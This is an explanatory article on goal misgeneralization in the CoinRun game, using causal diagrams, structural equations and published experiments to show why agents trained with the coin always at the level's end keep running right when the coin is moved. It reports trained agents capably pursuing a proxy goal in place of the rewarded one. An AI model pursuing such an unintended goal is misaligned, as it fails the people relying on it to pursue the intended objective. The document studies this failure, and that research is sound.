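# Why CoinRun agents learn to run right: a causal diagram of the coin at the end of the level

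## What is CoinRun, and what does a causal diagram show?

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers use to train and test reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The character starts at the left of a level, and the only reward is for reaching a coin, which is always at the far right during training. Agents learn to play the game very well. But when researchers put the coin somewhere else in the level, a trained agent generally runs past it, still dodging obstacles, and continues to the right-hand end, where the coin used to be. The reward was correct, since agents received it only for reaching the coin and never for running right. A causal diagram, a drawing with arrows from causes to their effects, helps explain how that reward could produce this behavior.

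The AI company OpenAI released CoinRun in 2018. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) gives the game's original rules. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes a revised version of CoinRun. The result with the moved coin uses the Procgen version and first appeared in 2021. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) is the standard account of it.

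### The game

Stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms lie between the character and the coin. The character dies if it touches a saw or an enemy or falls into a chasm. An episode, meaning one attempt at one level, ends when the character gets the coin, when it dies, or after 1,000 time steps. Episodes last about 100 steps on average, according to *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the OpenAI post that announced the game. In the Procgen version, the coin is worth 10 points and everything else, including covering distance and reaching the end of the level, is worth 0. An agent that reaches the end without the coin earns nothing and plays on until time runs out, as happens in the recordings on a web page titled *coinrun videos*.

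The coin is the only reward in CoinRun and is worth 10, so an agent's average score is ten times the share of levels in which it gets the coin. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues measured what score is trivially achievable in each game by training a policy with its view of the screen masked out. That policy scored about 5 in CoinRun, so an agent that sees nothing can still get the coin in about half the levels, presumably by heading right and jumping a lot.

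At each step, an ordinary agent receives a color picture of 64 by 64 pixels, centered on its own character. The software's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, lists an option to show the full level, but the centered view is the default. The coin is at the other end of the level, so it is probably outside the picture for most of a run, until the character gets near it. The agents in the moved-coin experiments also had no memory, and their networks processed only the current picture. While the coin is off screen, such an agent has to choose its moves based on whatever else the picture contains.

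OpenAI built CoinRun to measure generalization, the ability to handle levels that an agent has not seen in training. A program builds each level from a random seed, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited. In the original experiments, agents trained on only 100 levels got the coin in over 99% of those levels but in only about 67% of new ones. When Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues removed the limit on training levels and used a larger network, the agents succeeded in 98% of new levels. This is a demanding test of dodging and jumping, but it can't show what goal the agents use those skills to pursue, because the same program built the new levels and put the coin in the same place.

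### Policy, actor and critic

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which is usually zero in a game like CoinRun. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average total reward per episode. OpenAI's teaching page *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* also defines the value of a state as the total reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy.

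The CoinRun agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains a neural network with two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which gives a probability to each of the 15 button combinations the game accepts. The critic estimates value, a single number that predicts the reward still to come. In the CoinRun experiments, both outputs shared one image-processing network. Only the actor moves the character, but PPO uses the critic's predictions during training to evaluate the actor's choices.

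Training alternates between playing and updating. The current policy plays for a while (256 steps at a stretch in CoinRun, in many copies of the game at once), and then PPO goes back over the recorded steps and works out which actions turned out better than the critic had predicted. The basic quantity for a single step is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward on that step, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's predictions before and after the action, and γ is a discount factor slightly below one, 0.999 in these experiments. PPO adds up the δs of the steps that follow an action, giving later ones less weight. The update makes the action more likely in that situation if the sum is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO also limits how far one update can go, because large updates can wreck a policy that was working. At a typical setting, an update gains nothing further by making a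 good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before.

In CoinRun, r is zero on every step except the one on which the character touches the coin, so on all other steps δ depends only on the critic. On those steps, an action counts as good when it leads from a picture with a lower predicted reward to one with a higher predicted reward. The network never receives the reward as an input, nor any statement of what the reward is for. The coin influences the agent only through updates based on δ, over 200 million steps of play on 100,000 levels.

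### Goal misgeneralization

The intended objective is what the agent is rewarded for, which in CoinRun is collecting the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training. Going right and reaching the end of the level are both proxy goals, because an agent that pursues either one in ordinary levels will touch the coin without having to look for it.

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent earns little reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They credit the term to Rohin Shah and had earlier called it "objective robustness failure". "Goal" here describes a pattern in behavior. The agent only has to appear to optimize the different reward, so the definition doesn't require that the network contain a plan or any representation of a target.

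An agent can also score badly because it can't play. If new levels confuse it, so that it walks into a saw or gets stuck against a crate, its capabilities have failed to generalize, and it makes little sense to ask what it was trying to reach. An agent that crosses the whole level and misses the coin also gets zero reward, but its path is quite different from that of an agent that never gets across.

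Langosco and colleagues turn this difference into a formal test that compares two explanations of the path an agent followed. Either the path came from an agent pursuing some reward, or it came from a "device", a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action without any goal. Goal misgeneralization means that the reward is low and the path is more probable under the first explanation. They tried the test on a small grid where they could calculate the probabilities exactly. After the goal had moved, paths leading straight to its old location were rated goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for paths from a policy that had memorized one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun they counted outcomes instead, separating agents that died or got stuck from agents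 that reached the end without the coin.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward. If a designer had rewarded CoinRun agents for distance covered, an agent that ran past the coin would score well. The actual agent scores poorly when it runs past the coin, even though it is scored on the same reward that trained it. That reward is already correct, so the explanation must lie elsewhere in the training setup.

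### Causes, correlations and interventions

In standard CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so you can't tell by watching an agent play whether it is going for the coin or for the end of the level. Causal diagrams are designed for situations like this. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes its field as "the science of understanding the consequences of interventions", and a causal diagram is one way to write down what someone believes those consequences are.

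A causal diagram consists of variables, also called nodes, and arrows. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. Changing X can then change Y without going through any other variable in the diagram. Leaving out the arrow amounts to claiming that X has no direct influence on Y. Each variable also has a structural equation that states how its direct causes produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that the equations contain more information than the diagram, since an arrow shows that one variable depends on another but not how.

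A later part of *Causal Models* has an example with convenient numbers. Cheryl sometimes suffers from a potassium deficiency, on 20% of days. She can't feel it, but it has two effects. It makes her likely to grab a banana on her way to work, and it makes her likely to get a migraine. Bananas do nothing to cause or prevent migraines. With K for the deficiency, B for eating a banana and M for a migraine (each 1 for yes and 0 for no), the diagram is

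B ← K → M

K is a common cause, a variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together. The probability of a banana is 90% on deficient days and 10% on other days, and the probabilities are the same for a migraine. We can write this as structural equations by setting B and M each equal to K, except for separate random flips that each occur on one day in ten.

Suppose a friend keeps a diary of Cheryl's breakfasts and headaches. Cheryl gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and about 12% of the days when she doesn't. Eating a banana is evidence of a deficiency that causes migraines, so the friend can use it to predict them, but the diary gives Cheryl no reason to give up bananas.

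Suppose the friend makes Cheryl eat a banana every morning, whatever her potassium level. This is an intervention, written do(B = 1). In the equations, it replaces the rule for B with B = 1 and leaves the other rules alone. In the diagram, it deletes the arrow from K to B, because the deficiency no longer affects whether she eats a banana. Eating one is therefore no longer evidence that she is deficient. Her chance of a migraine is now 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, the same as her average over all days, and forbidding bananas would also give 0.26. The probability of a migraine is 65% when we observe B = 1 but 26% under do(B = 1), and the difference is due entirely to the deficiency, which causes both the banana eating and the migraines.

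The diary alone could not have settled this, even if it had recorded potassium levels. Once we know K, also knowing B does not help us predict M. This is true under three diagrams: the common cause above, a chain B → K → M in which bananas cause the deficiency, and a chain M → K → B in which migraines cause it. Interventions can distinguish them. If bananas caused the deficiency, making Cheryl eat one every day would raise her migraine rate to 65%. Curing the deficiency would cut the rate to 10% under the common-cause diagram, but leave it at 26% if migraines caused the deficiency.

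The same reasoning works on trained agents, where interventions are easy because the experimenter controls the whole environment. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes two agents trained to find a reward pill at one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained in mazes where the floor always matched the pill's position, with sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. Observation alone did not distinguish the agents, since each went left 99.6% of the time when the pill was on the left. The researchers then set the pill's position independently of the floor. With the pill forced to the left, agent B still went left 99.6% of the time, but agent A did so only 54% of the time because it had been choosing by the floor.

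In their diagram of the maze, the floor and the pill share an unobserved common cause, which plays the same role as the potassium deficiency in Cheryl's case. Nobody seems to have published such a diagram for CoinRun. Drawing one requires the documented facts of the game, starting with the program that places the coin.

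## How does the level generator decide where the coin goes?

CoinRun's level generator, the program that builds each level, always puts the coin at the right-hand end. Most of what lies between the character and the coin changes from level to level.

### From a seed to a level

The generator starts with a seed, a whole number. The same seed always produces the same level, and there are 2³² possible seeds, or about 4.3 billion. You can't tell anything about a level from its seed. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) complain about this in *C-Procgen*, and point out that the developers hard-coded the choices that turn a seed into a level. Their modified version of Procgen turns more than 200 of these choices, across all 16 games, into settings that a user can change, including the number of sections in a level and how well the character jumps.

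Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues describe what the original generator does with a seed. It first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. Several later choices depend on that difficulty:

- how many sections the level has
- how long and how high each section is
- how often obstacles appear

The paper doesn't give the ranges for the number and length of sections, but levels vary a lot, since an optimal agent needs 50 to 500 time steps to finish one.

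Suppose, for example, that one seed produces a level with two sections of 10 tiles each, and another produces a level with six sections of 15 tiles each. The coin is 20 tiles from the start in the first level and 90 in the second, but it is at the end of both.

Once a level exists, the game adds no more randomness. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues note that all the Procgen games are deterministic, so the same button presses in the same level always have the same result. Any randomness in a CoinRun episode therefore comes from either the seed or the agent's choice of actions.

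### What varies and what doesn't

For the Procgen version, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues list what the generator controls in CoinRun: the number and types of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and types of obstacles. It also picks the artwork and the background. The coin's location is not on the list. Together, the two papers imply that the following vary between levels:

- the distance from the start to the end
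- the height of the sections
- the crates
- the kind, number and position of the obstacles
- the artwork and background

These stay the same in every standard level:

- the character starts at the far left
- there is exactly one coin, always worth the same reward
- the coin is at the far right

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper on the moved coin and later became the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization. The 2022 version adds that the coin in training levels is typically just to the left of a wall that closes off the level, so an agent that reaches the coin has also gone as far right as it can and reached a wall.

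In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) use two reward functions to express the problem. R pays 1 when the agent first gets the coin, and R′ pays 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. If the coin is always at the end, R = R′, so the same policies are best for both, and no amount of play in standard levels can distinguish the two functions.

### Training on more levels

A natural response is to train on more levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2018, to study overfitting rather than goals. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, for 256 million time steps each. They measured how often the agents got the coin, averaging each result over 10,000 episodes, and repeated the whole experiment five times with new training sets. They used two networks, a small one with three convolutional layers and a deeper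 one called IMPALA, the type Koch and colleagues later used in the moved-coin experiments.

| Training levels | IMPALA, training levels (%) | IMPALA, new levels (%) | Small network, new levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 66.79 |
| 500 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 70.54 |
| 1,000 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 72.51 |
| 2,000 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 75.60 |
| 4,000 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 78.35 |
| 8,000 | 98.13 | 97.29 | 84.02 |
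| 12,000 | 98.14 | 97.51 | 86.41 |
| 16,000 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 87.58 |
| Unlimited | 98.11 | 98.29 | 90.04 |

The IMPALA agents' gap in performance between familiar and new levels shrank steadily as the number of training levels grew. It disappeared when the supply of levels was unlimited, in which case the agents saw about two million different levels during training.

The coin was also at the end of the test levels, so an agent could score 98.29% whether it looked for the coin or only tried to reach the end.

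The paper says training and test levels came from the same distribution, but the notes that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues published with the code say test levels come from "the set of all high difficulty levels". The bottom row of the table suggests the test levels were not much harder, since the IMPALA agents did equally well on both sets. Either way, the coin is at the far right at every difficulty.

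The researchers also added other kinds of variety to training on 500 levels. In one experiment they covered parts of each picture with randomly colored rectangles, and in another they sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. Both changes improved performance in new levels, but neither moved the coin.

This kind of variety may even be necessary for goal misgeneralization. Koch and colleagues list a diverse training environment as a prerequisite, because agents trained on too few situations tend to memorize sequences of actions that stop working when anything changes. To run past the coin and reach the end, an agent must be good at crossing levels it has never seen. The 100,000 training levels in the moved-coin experiments were more than enough to teach this skill.

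### A design choice

According to Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, Procgen games generally place objects at random, with every valid location equally likely. In Maze, for example, the player is a mouse looking for cheese, and the standard game puts the cheese at a random spot. Koch and colleagues had to modify Maze to get a version with the cheese always in one corner. CoinRun is an exception because it puts the coin at the end of the level. Ninja, another platform game in the collection, does the same with its reward, a mushroom.

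In CoinRun-Platforms, a variant of CoinRun from the same 2018 paper, the generator scatters several coins randomly across the platforms of each level. A single option in the CoinRun code selects this variant. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The episode continues until the agent has every coin, dies or runs out of time, so an agent that only ran right would usually leave coins behind. The levels are also larger, and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps.

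This version is much harder to learn. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues gave the agents a memory, which they need to explore well, and trained them for 2 billion time steps, about eight times as long as in CoinRun. Training still hadn't fully converged by then. With unlimited levels, convergence took about 6 billion steps.

The coin may always be in the same direction because the researchers wanted CoinRun to be "tractable for existing algorithms", and this placement means an agent without memory never has to search for the coin. This is a plausible guess, but the researchers don't give it as their reason. Comparing CoinRun with CoinRun-Platforms doesn't show how much difficulty comes from scattering the coins, because CoinRun-Platforms also has more coins and bigger levels.

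### The 2018 and Procgen versions

CoinRun has two main versions, and the experiments in this area don't all use the same one. The best-documented difference concerns speed. An agent needs to know how fast its character is moving to time a jump well, and a single still picture doesn't show this. The 2018 version painted two small squares in the upper left corner of the picture, one for horizontal velocity and one for vertical. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues also tried giving the agent several successive pictures or a memory. Both worked, but agents learned fastest with the painted squares.

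The Procgen version leaves the squares out by default. Its documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*, says this makes the game "significantly more difficult". Because the agents in the moved-coin experiments also saw only one picture at a time, they had to judge their jumps without a direct indication of speed. Some of their deaths may be due to this and have nothing to do with the coin.

Procgen also has "easy" and "hard" settings, which change the whole distribution of levels. The moved-coin experiments of Koch and colleagues used "hard", the default. A particular level's difficulty doesn't always match its setting, and Tan and colleagues show "easy" levels that are harder than "hard" ones. Two other settings are meant for special tests. For CoinRun, "memory" makes the world larger, and "exploration" restricts training to one hand-picked difficult level, where agents trained with PPO earned no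 reward in 200 million steps. In both versions of the game, the documented position of the coin is the far right.

### How researchers moved the coin

The Procgen documentation lists options for the set of seeds, the artwork, the background and the agent's view, but none for the position of the coin. To move it, researchers had to change the game's source code, which is public. The change is manageable because the code specific to each game is often less than 300 lines.

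Koch and colleagues changed the placement rule so that the coin could appear in a random place that the character can reach. For testing, they applied the new rule to every level and used levels the agents had not seen. Agents trained on 100,000 levels should have little trouble with new levels alone, so a large change in behavior is most likely due to the coin's new position.

Koch and colleagues also mixed moved-coin levels into training. They trained separate agents with α at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10%, where α is the fraction of training levels in which the generator uses the random rule instead of the standard one. At α = 2%, the standard rule puts the coin at the end of the level in 98 out of 100 training levels, and the random rule puts it at a random reachable place in the other two.

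In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with their own change to the generator, which they describe in more detail. Their generator first picks a horizontal position for the coin, as a percentage of the level's length, then lets the coin fall at that position until it lands on something solid.

The experimenter sets how far to the left the coin can go. If the limit is 80%, the generator places the coin at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length with equal probability, so a third of the coins are at the end. With a limit of 50% there are six possible positions, and with a limit of 100% the coin is always at the end, as in the standard game. Shah and colleagues used the first 10⁸ − 1 levels for training and later ones for testing.

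Koch and colleagues varied how often the coin moved, and a moved coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move and applied the same range to every level. Neither group changed the reward, but R and R′ are no longer equal when the coin is away from the end of the level.

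## What does the causal diagram of CoinRun look like?

A causal diagram of CoinRun has to link how the generator builds a level to what happens when an agent plays it, and seven variables are enough to do this. The diagram below is reconstructed from documented facts about the game, and someone else might reasonably draw it in more detail. For example, it omits the artwork and background, which change the picture an agent receives but not the position of the coin.

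### Variables and equations

The diagram starts with the seed, S. In the moved-coin experiments, the game picked each training level from a set of 100,000. Nothing else in the diagram affects that pick, so no arrow points to S.

The seed, S, determines the difficulty, D, which is 1, 2 or 3. S and D determine L, the distance in tiles from the start of the level to its right-hand end. Two levels of equal difficulty can differ in length because the seed also affects length directly.

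K is the position of the coin, also in tiles from the start. The standard placement rule makes K equal to L. The coin's height matters once the coin is in the middle of a level and the character can pass over or under it.

P is the character's path through the level, a single variable that covers up to 1,000 time steps. Déletang and colleagues, who ran the maze experiment with the reward pill, write out such a process one step at a time: the state of the world produces an observation, the observation updates the agent's memory, the memory produces an action, and the action changes the state of the world. CoinRun agents have no memory, so each picture leads directly to an action. P depends on the obstacles (and therefore on S), on the trained policy, and on chance, because the policy only gives probabilities for the buttons. It may also depend on L and K.

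The last two variables are outcomes. E is 1 if the character reaches the end of the level and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 if it gets the coin and 0 otherwise. The structural equations in standard training are:

- D = f(S)
- L = g(S, D)
- K = L
- P = h(S, L, K, policy, chance)
- E = 1 if P reaches position L, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if P touches the coin at K, otherwise 0
- reward = 10Y

The main part of the diagram looks like this:

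```
S ──→ D ──→ L ─────→ E
            │        ↑
            │        P
            ↓        ↓
            K ─────→ Y ──→ reward
```

To keep the drawing readable, it leaves out the arrow from S straight to L and all the arrows into P.

There is no arrow from E to the reward, because reaching the end pays nothing. E and Y nevertheless vary together, for two reasons. P affects both of them, since a character that falls into a chasm halfway neither reaches the end nor gets the coin. L also affects both. It fixes where the end is and, through the placement rule, where the coin is:

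E ← L → K → Y

This is the same common-cause pattern as Cheryl's potassium deficiency, with one extra step. The deficiency only made bananas and migraines likely to occur together, but in training the coin is always at the end of the level (K = L). A path that reaches the end also reaches the coin, so E = Y in every training episode. Langosco and colleagues call the proxy "perfectly correlated" with the intended objective in training.

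There is always a trivial arrow from K to P, because touching the coin ends the episode and so ends the path. Whether the coin's position also affects the route before that depends on the agent. It does if the agent steers towards the coin when it comes on screen. If the agent heads for the end wall, its route depends on L, and if it keeps going right until something stops it, its route hardly depends on K or L. All three agents would behave alike in standard levels, so we can't tell from the training record which arrows into P are real.

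### A switch for the placement rule

The equation K = L is a line of code that researchers have changed. We can represent this by adding a switch variable W with an arrow to K. K equals L when W is "end" and is a random reachable position in the level when W is "random". The rest of the diagram stays the same.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal basis for such a switch by adding "mechanism variables" to causal diagrams. Each controls how an ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. In the paper's example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right, and ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone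 changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will choose left. The position of the cheese on one occasion is an ordinary variable, while the probability that it is on the right is a mechanism variable, as is W.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on its policy, which it can adapt to, from those made afterwards, which it can't. Langosco and colleagues made both kinds in CoinRun. Setting W to "random" in some of the training levels was an early intervention, because PPO could still adjust the network. Setting it to "random" only in the test levels was a late one, because the network was frozen by then.

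Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. By the same reasoning, a reinforcement-learning process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't, so a trained CoinRun network would not qualify even though it is usually called an agent.

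The "random" setting is also a weaker intervention than forcing Cheryl to eat a banana. An experimenter who puts the coin at tile 12 in every level performs do(K = 12), which cuts the arrow from L to K. The random rule instead replaces the equation for K with a different equation, which Kenton and colleagues call a soft intervention. L still influences K, because the coin has to be inside the level and so will on average be further from the start in longer levels, but K no longer has to equal L. The switch could also have more than two settings. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, the limit on how far left the coin can go in effect provides a range of settings from "always at the end" to "anywhere".

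*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, and that one can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism variables. Their procedure for detecting agents finds an agent in one drawing and none in the other. This is a problem for the procedure, but it matters little here because W isn't being used to detect agents. Two separate diagrams, one for each placement rule, would give the same predictions as a single diagram with W as a switch. W also represents a specific edit that the researchers made to the source code.

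### Three invented levels

An invented example shows how the switch affects the reward. It has two agents, both skilled enough never to die. The end-seeker takes the easiest route to the right-hand end and ignores the coin. The coin-seeker goes to the coin, wherever it is.

| W | End (L) | Coin (K) | End-seeker's reward | Coin-seeker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| end | 48 | 48 | 10 | 10 |
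| end | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| random | 20 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| random | 48 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| random | 90 | 65 | 0 | 10 |

With W at "end", both agents average 10 points, so if training could only choose between these two policies, the rewards wouldn't favor either one. The blog post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* describes reward as a way of selecting among policies, which in CoinRun selects for both "move towards the coin" and "always move to the right".

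With W at "random", the coin-seeker still averages 10 and the end-seeker averages 3.3. In the levels of 20 and 90 tiles, the coin is on a high ledge and the end-seeker runs underneath it. In the level of 48 tiles, the coin is on the floor along the route, so the end-seeker touches it by accident and earns the full reward. Because both agents earn the same reward in that level, a single level with a moved coin is weak evidence about what an agent is doing.

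### A fixed rule and a varying length

The placement rule is the same in every training level, and a constant can't be correlated with anything, so it may seem wrong to say the rule causes a correlation.

The common cause is L, not the placement rule. The rule is the arrow from L to K. For L and K to be correlated, L must vary and the rule must make K vary with it. In the invented levels, L is 20, 48 and 90, and the rule K = L gives K the same three values. If the rule had been "put the coin at tile 15", it would have been just as fixed, but K would not have varied with L. If every level had been 48 tiles long, K = L would still have held, but neither variable would have varied.

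The objection is partly right about W. In standard training W is always "end", so it would be strange to assign it a probability as we do for the other variables. Statisticians who use such switches call them regime indicators and generally don't assign them probabilities either. According to *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013), a regime indicator has "the logical status of a parameter, rather than a random variable". Its value determines which set of probabilities applies. The statement "E and Y always agree" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies W, because it is true for W = "end" and false for W = "random".

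Data from one setting of the switch don't necessarily apply to another. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) uses a regime indicator with an "idle" value, at which a variable takes its natural value, and other values at which an experimenter sets it. Anyone who uses only idle data to predict the effects of setting the variable has to assume some relationship between the regimes and justify it. The usual assumption is modularity. Under this assumption, as *Causal Discovery from Changes* (2013) explains it, each variable and its direct causes form an autonomous mechanism, so one mechanism can change while the others stay the same.

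In medicine or economics, researchers often have to assume modularity without being able to verify it. The assumption is easy to defend in CoinRun because the researchers changed the placement rule in the source code and left the frozen network the same. But modularity doesn't predict what the agent will do. The function h, which produces the path, is unchanged, but it now receives images that were absent from training, such as a coin in the middle of a level or an end wall with no coin beside it. The diagram implies that E and Y can now differ, but someone has to run the agent to find out how often they do.

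### Going right does cause the agent to get the coin

Bananas had no effect on Cheryl's migraines, so it was easy to call the link between them spurious. In a standard CoinRun level, however, going right does cause the agent to get the coin. If it stood still, it would earn nothing. An experimenter could confirm this by taking over the controls and moving the character to the end of the level, and would find the coin there every time. So why call the agent's strategy a mistake about causes?

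The effect is real, and the diagram shows it as the arrow from P to Y. But Y also depends on K, so the effect of a given path depends on where the coin is, which in turn depends on the switch. If we force the character along the end-seeker's route in the invented levels, it gets the coin in all three when W is at "end" but in only one when W is at "random". Going right reliably gets the coin only when W is at "end", a condition that always held in training and that nobody had told the agent about.

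Reaching the end is linked to getting the reward but does not itself cause it. If an experimenter removed the coin and left the rest of the level unchanged, the character would score 0 even if it reached the end.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) diagrams a general version of this part of the problem. The reward depends on a feature z₁ but not on another feature, z₂. Because the two are highly correlated in the training data, a network can wrongly model the reward as a function of z₂. In CoinRun, which the paper mentions as a related case, z₁ would be touching the coin and z₂ would be reaching the end. However, the paper studies reward functions that a network learns from human preferences, whereas CoinRun's reward is programmed and correct from the start. The paper's diagram also doesn't explain why z₁ and z₂ are correlated.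 In CoinRun, they are correlated because the training levels always place the coin at the end, so placing it elsewhere would remove the correlation.

"Spurious correlation" is therefore a fair description of E and Y, but not of the relationship between going right and getting the coin. An agent that has learned to go right has learned something true, but only of its training levels.

### The missing data

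Each training episode ends in one of two ways. Either the agent dies or runs out of time, so E = 0 and Y = 0, or it gets the coin at the end of the level, so E = 1 and Y = 1. The other two combinations, reaching the end without the coin and getting the coin somewhere else, don't occur in any of the 100,000 training levels.

Langosco and colleagues compare this to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer a reward function from observed behavior. They borrow the term "experimental unidentifiability" from Amin and Singh (2016) for cases where the behavior is optimal under two different reward functions, and only situations that haven't come up would distinguish them. In CoinRun, those are the situations where K differs from L.

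This may seem surprising, because a reinforcement-learning agent acts, whereas Cheryl's friend only kept a diary. Each button press is a small intervention on the character's position, so the training record shows what happens when the character jumps or turns back at a particular point. Such experience can correct some causal mistakes. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* examines agents that try to influence a variable that is correlated with their objective but doesn't reliably cause it. In its simple example, an off-policy method, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose, made this mistake, while an on-policy method, which learns from the actions of its current policy, did not.

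PPO is an on-policy method, but this doesn't help in CoinRun because none of the agent's actions move the coin. The agent can freely intervene on P but not on K.

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, studied a case in which the agent's own actions were enough to resolve a spurious correlation. They start with the example of a rooster that crows before every sunrise. Someone who has always lived near roosters might rely on them to predict sunrise, and could learn that the sun rises without them by moving somewhere that has none.

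Their experiments used a small grid world where an agent eats food to stay alive, collects keys, and uses the keys to open chests for a reward. A separate program built a causal model of the game from the agent's play, by predicting each feature from the features one step earlier. In two of the three environments, the layout meant the agent usually had a key by the time it ate. The food signal was also noisy and sometimes showed food in cells where there was none. In the program's causal model, keys and food together improved the agent's health, when in fact only food did.

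To correct such errors, Volodin and colleagues paid the agent to look for counterexamples, in three different ways:

- To test a suspected arrow from one feature to another, they rewarded the agent for making the first feature high while the second was low.
- To test a single feature, they rewarded the agent for setting it to a chosen value.
- In the most general version, they rewarded the agent for reaching situations that the current causal model predicted badly.

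The counterexample in this game is to open a chest, which uses up the key, and then eat without a key. The program found the correct model more often with data from such play, and extremely rarely without it. Rewarding bad predictions worked best in the environment where all three methods were compared, because the other two depend on picking the right arrow or feature to test. In the third environment, which placed its items at random, the program found the correct model without any special rewards.

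Suppose we tried the first method in CoinRun to test whether reaching the end produces the coin. We would reward the agent with E − Y, which gives it a point for reaching the end without the coin. In standard levels E always equals Y, so every policy would get a reward of 0 and PPO would have nothing to reinforce. The agent in the grid world could get rid of its key, but the CoinRun agent can remove the coin only by collecting it. So someone else has to move the coin, just as the keys and the food were placed at random in the third grid world.

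### The grass-sand maze

The most similar published diagram is the one Déletang and colleagues drew for their T-shaped maze. Agent A had trained only with matching floor and pill, and agent B with all four combinations of the two.

Their diagram has four variables: the pill's location, the floor type, the end of the maze that the agent chooses, and C, an unobserved common cause of the pill's location and the floor type. Pill and floor can each affect the agent's choice:

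pill ← C → floor

pill → choice ← floor

The researchers worked as if they knew nothing about how the agents had trained. They picked one of the two matching mazes at random, randomly decided whether to switch the pill to the other side, and recorded which end the agent reached. In another test, they set the floor at random instead. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs.

| Condition | Choice counted | Agent A | Agent B |
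|---|---|---|---|
| Pill observed on the left | left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill observed on the right | right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Pill put on the left | left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Pill put on the right | right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Floor set to the "left" type | left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Floor set to the "right" type | right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

The paper's text pairs sand with the left, but the floor results in its table pair grass with the left, so the floors in the last two rows are labeled by side. The 0.996 probably represents a perfect record, because the paper's estimation method starts from a flat prior, under which 250 successes in 250 runs give 251/252.

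The gap between the first and third rows comes from how each calculation weights the two floors. When the pill is merely observed on the left, the floor is always the "left" type, so only the matching mazes count. For the intervention, Déletang and colleagues use what is known as the adjustment formula:

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor)

The sum weights each of the two floors by how common it is overall, because placing the pill by hand cuts the arrow from C to the pill. If agent A follows the floor perfectly and the two floors are equally common, it goes left almost always on one floor and almost never on the other, so the formula gives about 0.5. The measured values, 0.536 and 0.473, are close to that. Agent B instead follows the pill wherever the researchers put it, and setting the floor leaves its choice at about fifty-fifty.

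The pill corresponds to the coin and the floor to the end of the level. Agent A's training resembles standard CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level, and agent B's resembles training with moved coins. The one difference between the diagrams is that Déletang and colleagues needed a hidden variable C to explain why pill and floor matched, while in CoinRun the length of the level directly determines the coin's position, through a documented rule. They warn that finding the confounding factor can be much harder than discovering that there is a problem. In their maze, the factor was easy to spot because the floor was visible.

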